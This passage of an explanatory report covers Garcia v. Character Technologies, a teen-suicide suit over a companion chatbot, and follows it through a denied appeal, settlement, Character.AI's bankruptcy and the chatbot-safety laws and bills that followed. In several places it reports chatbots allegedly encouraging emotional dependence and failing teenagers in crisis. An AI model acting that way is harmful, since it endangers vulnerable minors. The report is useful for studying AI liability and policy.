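Defendants who lose a motion to dismiss usually can't appeal until the case ends. Federal law allows an exception if the judge certifies that the order involves a controlling and debatable question of law, and that an immediate appeal could end the case sooner. Character Technologies and Google asked Conway for that certification.

FIRE argued that the speech question could resolve the whole case and that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It gave the example of *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 decision whose broad reading of Section 230 hundreds of courts then adopted. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade groups, supported Google's request. Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reports that Conway refused all four requests to file amicus briefs because she found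 the briefs unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal.

Garcia's side replied that the speech questions might be important or controversial but would do little to move the case forward, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025). On 15 July 2025, Conway refused permission for an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she refused because the suit would continue even if the defendants won the appeal, and because the appeals court would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations rather than a pure question of law.

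### What the order established, and how others have used it

Conway ruled only that these claims were plausible enough to proceed. She did not decide whether the app was defective, whether Google knew of any defect, or whether the defendants' conduct caused Sewell's death. A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district, though they can adopt its reasoning. Conway could also have revised the order at any time before final judgment.

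Lawyers describe the product ruling differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, treats the order as confirmation that courts are extending their approach to social media design to AI chatbots. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question of whether the chatbot was a product "remained open". The Chambers reading is closer to the order's text, since Conway ruled that the app was a product for some purposes. But she left open which of Garcia's allegations would count as design once the evidence was in.

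It is unclear how many later judges have adopted or rejected her reasoning. The National Law Review cites the order as part of a growing wave of product-liability suits over LLMs, including a consolidated action against OpenAI. However, a judge can let such a suit continue without following Conway. In April 2026 another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed a wrongful-death case over ChatGPT to proceed. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he did so on the procedural ground that related state proceedings would not resolve all the claims.

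### The settlement

Garcia and the defendants disclosed in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, but did not announce a sum. They settled before Conway had ruled on the merits, which left her order in place without review by an appeals court.

The settlement also left the hardest factual questions unanswered, because no court had weighed the evidence on them. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove that a defect in the app, and not only Sewell's other difficulties, led to his death. Both sides would probably have called experts on adolescent mental health and on whether a safer version of the app was feasible in 2023. The defendants could have challenged the small number of tests her lawyers ran, and Garcia could have used the company's internal documents to strengthen her case. The settlement is not evidence for either side, because companies settle both strong and weak claims to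 avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month while defending itself against lawsuits and investigations (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026). Legal costs may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company had been losing money well before Garcia sued.

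Two buyers won the auction in December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new investment vehicle, is to take over the app, the brand and the AI models. Character.ai values that bid at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's technology and for certain legal claims the company holds.

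The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month. State attorneys general objected to transferring users' private conversations. The company says that under-18s' accounts will not go to the buyer.

The bankruptcy makes it harder for other families with claims against Character.AI to recover money. A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. The company also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so people with existing claims would generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds and any insurance, not from the new owner. The two bids include a total of $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's reported debts, and secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are normally paid first. If Character.AI still owed Garcia part of her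 settlement, she might also have to claim the rest as a creditor.

The pause does not normally protect other defendants, so suits against Google or the founders can usually continue. The legal theories against Google may therefore be more useful to other families now than when Conway allowed them, because Google can afford to pay a judgment and what remains of Character Technologies may not be able to.

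## Did the case change chatbot-safety policy?

Garcia's case helped bring about SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, and supporters of several bills in Congress cited the case as an example. None of those federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Many other measures came after the lawsuit, but it is harder to show that the case caused them.

### CHT's claims of impact

In its case study, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) links the case to new bills, investigations and letters from senators. The best evidence for this is a sponsor or official document citing Sewell's death, or a record of Garcia working for the measure. Timing alone is weak evidence because legislators had several other reasons to worry about chatbots by late 2025.

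| CHT's claim | Evidence of a link to Garcia's case |
|---|---|
| Seven states introduced chatbot bills in 2025 | Strong for California, where the sponsor cited Sewell's death; CHT does not name the seven states |
| Senate offices wrote to chatbot companies | Plausible: two senators wrote to Character.AI and two rivals in April 2025, after the Florida and Texas suits |
| Senate hearings began to cover chatbots | Strong: Garcia testified at one |
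| Texas opened an investigation | Indirect: CHT itself traces it to the Texas families' suit |
| Campaigners asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate | A request is not a change in policy, though the FTC did later open an inquiry |
| The Justice Department examined Google's deal with Character.AI | Weak: its concern was competition, not child safety |

CHT writes that the state bills "directly" reflect a change in public debate spurred by cases like Garcia's. That wording is too strong, because CHT doesn't list the bills or cite a statement from any sponsor.

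### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Its author was Steve Padilla, a state senator from San Diego. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of an early version, quotes Padilla's argument that the death of a Florida teenager had shown "just how dangerous this technology can be for children". The analysis also describes Garcia's suit, but relies on newspaper reports rather than court papers. The publicity may therefore have influenced California lawmakers more than the legal argument did.

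Garcia campaigned for the bill herself, holding a press conference with Padilla and testifying at several hearings, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. CHT is not among the four supporting organisations on the committee's April list.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some duties starting as late as July 2027. Companies that offer companion chatbots in California must:

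- have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service
- remind minors that they are talking to an AI
- take steps to keep sexual content from minors
- disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- report each year on their crisis referrals.

People injured by a violation can sue. A California family could point to a specific rule that the company broke, which could spare them some of the argument over whether an app is a product.

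Padilla's office calls the law the first of its kind. New York had already enacted a law on companion chatbots, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* credits California with the first protections tailored to minors.

SB 243 covers only part of what Garcia's lawyers had asked for. It addresses sexual content and confusion about whether a chatbot is human. It also requires a crisis response, which the complaint's lists of safer designs did not include. But it still allows children to use companion chatbots, and allows those chatbots to say "um" and call themselves "I". The rules for minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so a child can avoid them by giving a false birth date.

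The April version was stricter. It would have required independent audits and required companies to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed both provisions before the final vote.

LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* reports that Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, a bill that child-safety advocates considered stronger. An early version targeted human-like companion chatbots likely to make a child emotionally attached. This was much closer to the central argument of Garcia's suit, so California rejected the demand that would have changed the product most while adopting the case's less contentious ones.

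After the signing, Garcia said the state had "ensured" that a companion chatbot could not talk to a child about suicide. The law requires companies to have safeguards, but it cannot guarantee this result because an LLM can still produce a reply that its maker tried to prevent.

### Garcia's testimony

On 16 September 2025, days after the California legislature passed SB 243, Garcia testified before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. In her written statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she asked Congress to:

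- protect state product-liability and consumer-protection law
- ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children
- require age checks, safety testing and crisis procedures
- give parents access to their children's data
- make clear that the First Amendment does not protect child exploitation through AI products
- keep investigating the industry's business practices.

The request about data came from Garcia's own case. She said her lawyers had been allowed to read her son's last messages but she had not, because Character Technologies claimed the messages were trade secrets.

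Her request about the First Amendment is the hardest for Congress to meet, because Congress cannot decide by statute what the Constitution protects. It can write narrower laws that are more likely to survive in court.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, less than two weeks after the hearing. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of consumers, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court when a system causes harm. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four grounds for a claim against a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. A company that deploys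 someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system.

For a family like Garcia's, the bill would settle whether a chatbot app is a product, which Judge Conway had decided only in part. The family would still have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and the company could argue that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

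The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that this could be unfair to companies that had no notice of the new rules. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says the federal act would override state law only where the two conflicted. This fits Garcia's request that Congress protect state liability law.

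Tech Justice Law Project (2025) said the bill "builds from the powerful testimonies" of its clients. The testimonies may have shaped the campaign for the bill, but it is doubtful that the bill was drafted from them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* says that Durbin previewed the bill at the hearing, so work on it had begun before Garcia testified. The sponsors' summary cites the deaths of "multiple teenagers" as a reason for the bill but does not name her case.

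There is no public evidence that CHT helped draft the bill. The sponsors' list of endorsers includes both organisations that represented Garcia, but not CHT. CHT praised the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* and looked forward to "working further" with the two senators. The phrase suggests some earlier contact, but CHT does not claim to have written any of the text.

CHT had also been promoting its own plan for AI liability. Like the AI LEAD Act, the plan would treat AI as a product. But it would also set risk-management standards and give developers that met them some protection from lawsuits, whereas the Act's sponsors say their bill prescribes no particular steps. Others had already recommended clearer liability for AI companies to Congress. CHT points to two witnesses who did so at a Senate hearing in 2024, a month before Garcia sued.

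### The GUARD Act and the state laws of 2026

Hawley's GUARD Act has a clearer connection to Garcia than the AI LEAD Act does. It would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification, and make chatbots disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots had sexually explicit exchanges with minors or urged them to harm themselves. Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026.

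K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that Hawley brought up Sewell's death at that committee meeting. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns for the bill, says that Garcia attended the vote with Maria Raine, Adam Raine's mother, and that more than 400 parents had written to the committee.

State legislatures moved faster. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. Washington passed HB 2225 in March, and Oregon passed a similar law. In June, New York's legislature passed S 9051, which would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and allow fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill needed the governor's signature to take effect.

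| Measure | Main rules for minors | Closest demand in Garcia's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Reminders that the chatbot is AI, limits on sexual content, crisis referrals | Explicit material for adults only |
| Washington HB 2225 | Disclosure, and reasonable measures against sexual content and prolonged emotional relationships | Fewer human-like features that encourage attachment |
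| New York S 9051 | No companion chatbots | Adults only |
| Federal GUARD Act | No AI companions, with age verification | Adults only, with effective age checks |

The newer measures resemble the suit's argument more closely than SB 243 did, because they treat emotional attachment as a harm in itself. This does not prove that the suit influenced them, since legislators could have found the same argument in Public Citizen's earlier report or in the debate over AB 1064.

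### Regulators and the company

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI on 12 December 2024, three days after the two Texas families sued. The timing supports CHT's view that the families' suit prompted the investigation. But Paxton was also investigating 14 other companies, including Instagram and Discord, under state laws on children's privacy and safety, so the chatbot cases were probably not the only reason.

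The FTC began its inquiry in September 2025 by ordering seven companies, including Character Technologies, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested their companion chatbots and limited harm to children. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. By then Garcia's suit was almost eleven months old, while the Raines had sued OpenAI only about two weeks earlier. Garcia's case probably helped put Character.AI on the list, but the more recent events better explain the inquiry's timing.

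Kentucky went further in January 2026, when its attorney general sued Character Technologies under state consumer-protection law. Garcia's settlement became public the same month, but a private settlement with one family does not prevent a state from seeking penalties and court orders on behalf of all its residents.

Character.AI itself made the change closest to what Garcia had wanted. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it said it would introduce better age checks. The company gave recent news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons, and also mentioned feedback from safety experts and parents. It said people were asking how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly.

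That last concern closely resembles Garcia's argument that the problem lay in the design and not only in particular messages. The company did not credit her suit, though a defendant would have good reason not to. The company was also facing the FTC inquiry and several other lawsuits, and Hawley had introduced the GUARD Act the day before. Garcia's case was part of that pressure, but no public evidence shows how much it contributed.

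### Other causes

The suit against OpenAI was probably the most important other cause. Padilla's office says that after learning in August 2025 of Adam Raine's death, Padilla wrote to every member of the California legislature stressing the need for safeguards. SB 243 passed the following month by 33 votes to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly. Concerns that included Sewell's death had already prompted the bill, but the Raine case may have helped it pass in the final weeks.

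Tech Justice Law Project worked on both cases, and the claims that JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* lists in the later suit follow the same structure as Garcia's. Her case may have affected policy partly by making the later suit easier to bring.

Press investigations of Meta mattered too. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2025) cited those words when it endorsed the AI LEAD Act. Garcia used the same phrase in her requests to Congress a month after the Reuters story, so her testimony also drew on a scandal unrelated to Character.AI.

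The campaign for children's online safety is older than any of these cases. In July 2024, three months before Garcia sued, the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would give online platforms a duty of care towards minors. Garcia's case added chatbots to the campaign's concerns, and parts of the later chatbot debate extend that earlier fight.

### The case against these measures

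The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed the April version of SB 243 on free-speech grounds. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest and is pursuing it in the least restrictive way. EFF accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest, but objected that the bill did not clearly define what a company's crisis procedure had to contain, so companies could not know when they had complied.

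This criticism is stronger against some rules than others. The committee's analysis notes that courts are more tolerant of laws requiring businesses to disclose information, which makes the reminders that a chatbot is AI easier to defend. Legislators dropped the rule against encouraging people to use chatbots more, which EFF had attacked as a restriction on adults. A ban on companion chatbots for minors is more vulnerable to the criticism because it blocks entire conversations, including the harmless parts. Its defenders could reply that a chatbot's output may not be speech, but Conway left that question open.

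Age verification raises a privacy problem, since a company cannot reliably exclude children without also checking adults. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* says the GUARD Act would require users of AI companions to provide identity documents, biometric data or financial data. Critics told The Record that companies might block minors from homework help or even search engines because the bill defines chatbots so broadly and sets such high fines, up to $100,000 per violation.

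Hawley replied that the bill would not affect schools' educational chatbots, and its sponsors argue that the danger to children justifies strong measures. The exemption does not cover a child who uses an ordinary chatbot at home. A narrower definition of "companion" would answer the objection better.

Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, proposes an alternative in which parents would mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark and block the child. Adults would not need to prove their age. The approach is less intrusive, but it could miss a child using an adult's device. Garcia's complaint alleges that Sewell opened a new account on his mother's computer, which would have had no such mark. The approach also depends on parents knowing enough to mark the device.

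Others worry that liability will deprive people of useful products. The American Enterprise Institute argues that special liability rules for AI discourage companies from using it even where it would improve on human decisions. The institute was writing about fields such as hiring and lending, so its argument applies only loosely to companion apps. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors answer that they are extending ordinary product law to AI, and Hawley compared a harmful chatbot to a defective toy car that injures a child.

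The comparison works less well for a conversation than for a missing age check, because it is much harder to say when a conversation is defective. Companies unsure what counts as defective might make their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all, which could leave a distressed teenager with less help. CHT's idea of protecting developers that meet set standards would reduce this uncertainty, but if the standards were weak, it would also protect developers with poor safeguards.

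### Federal law in December 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026) says no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children. The FTC can still use its general powers to act against unfair or deceptive practices, but nobody has to show that a chatbot is safe for children before releasing it.

The two chambers of Congress disagree about how much to require. On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, 267 to 117. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the act would make chatbots disclose that they are AI but leaves out KOSA's duty of care. Supporters say states could still pass stronger laws, while 44 attorneys general warned that the act might limit their power to enforce such laws.

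On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a rival package. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reports that the package includes "family accounts" that would let parents manage a child's use of AI chatbots, and a duty of care for social media platforms. NetChoice objected that the duty of care would give federal officials more say over what children can read. The House and Senate planned to negotiate in the autumn but had not enacted a compromise by the end of November.

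Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a duty of care that covers chatbot developers directly, with tests of whether chatbots are safe for minors and published results. It argues that voluntary promises are not enough and cites an October 2026 assessment by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. OpenAI had built that version with extra safeguards for teenagers, two years after Garcia filed her suit.
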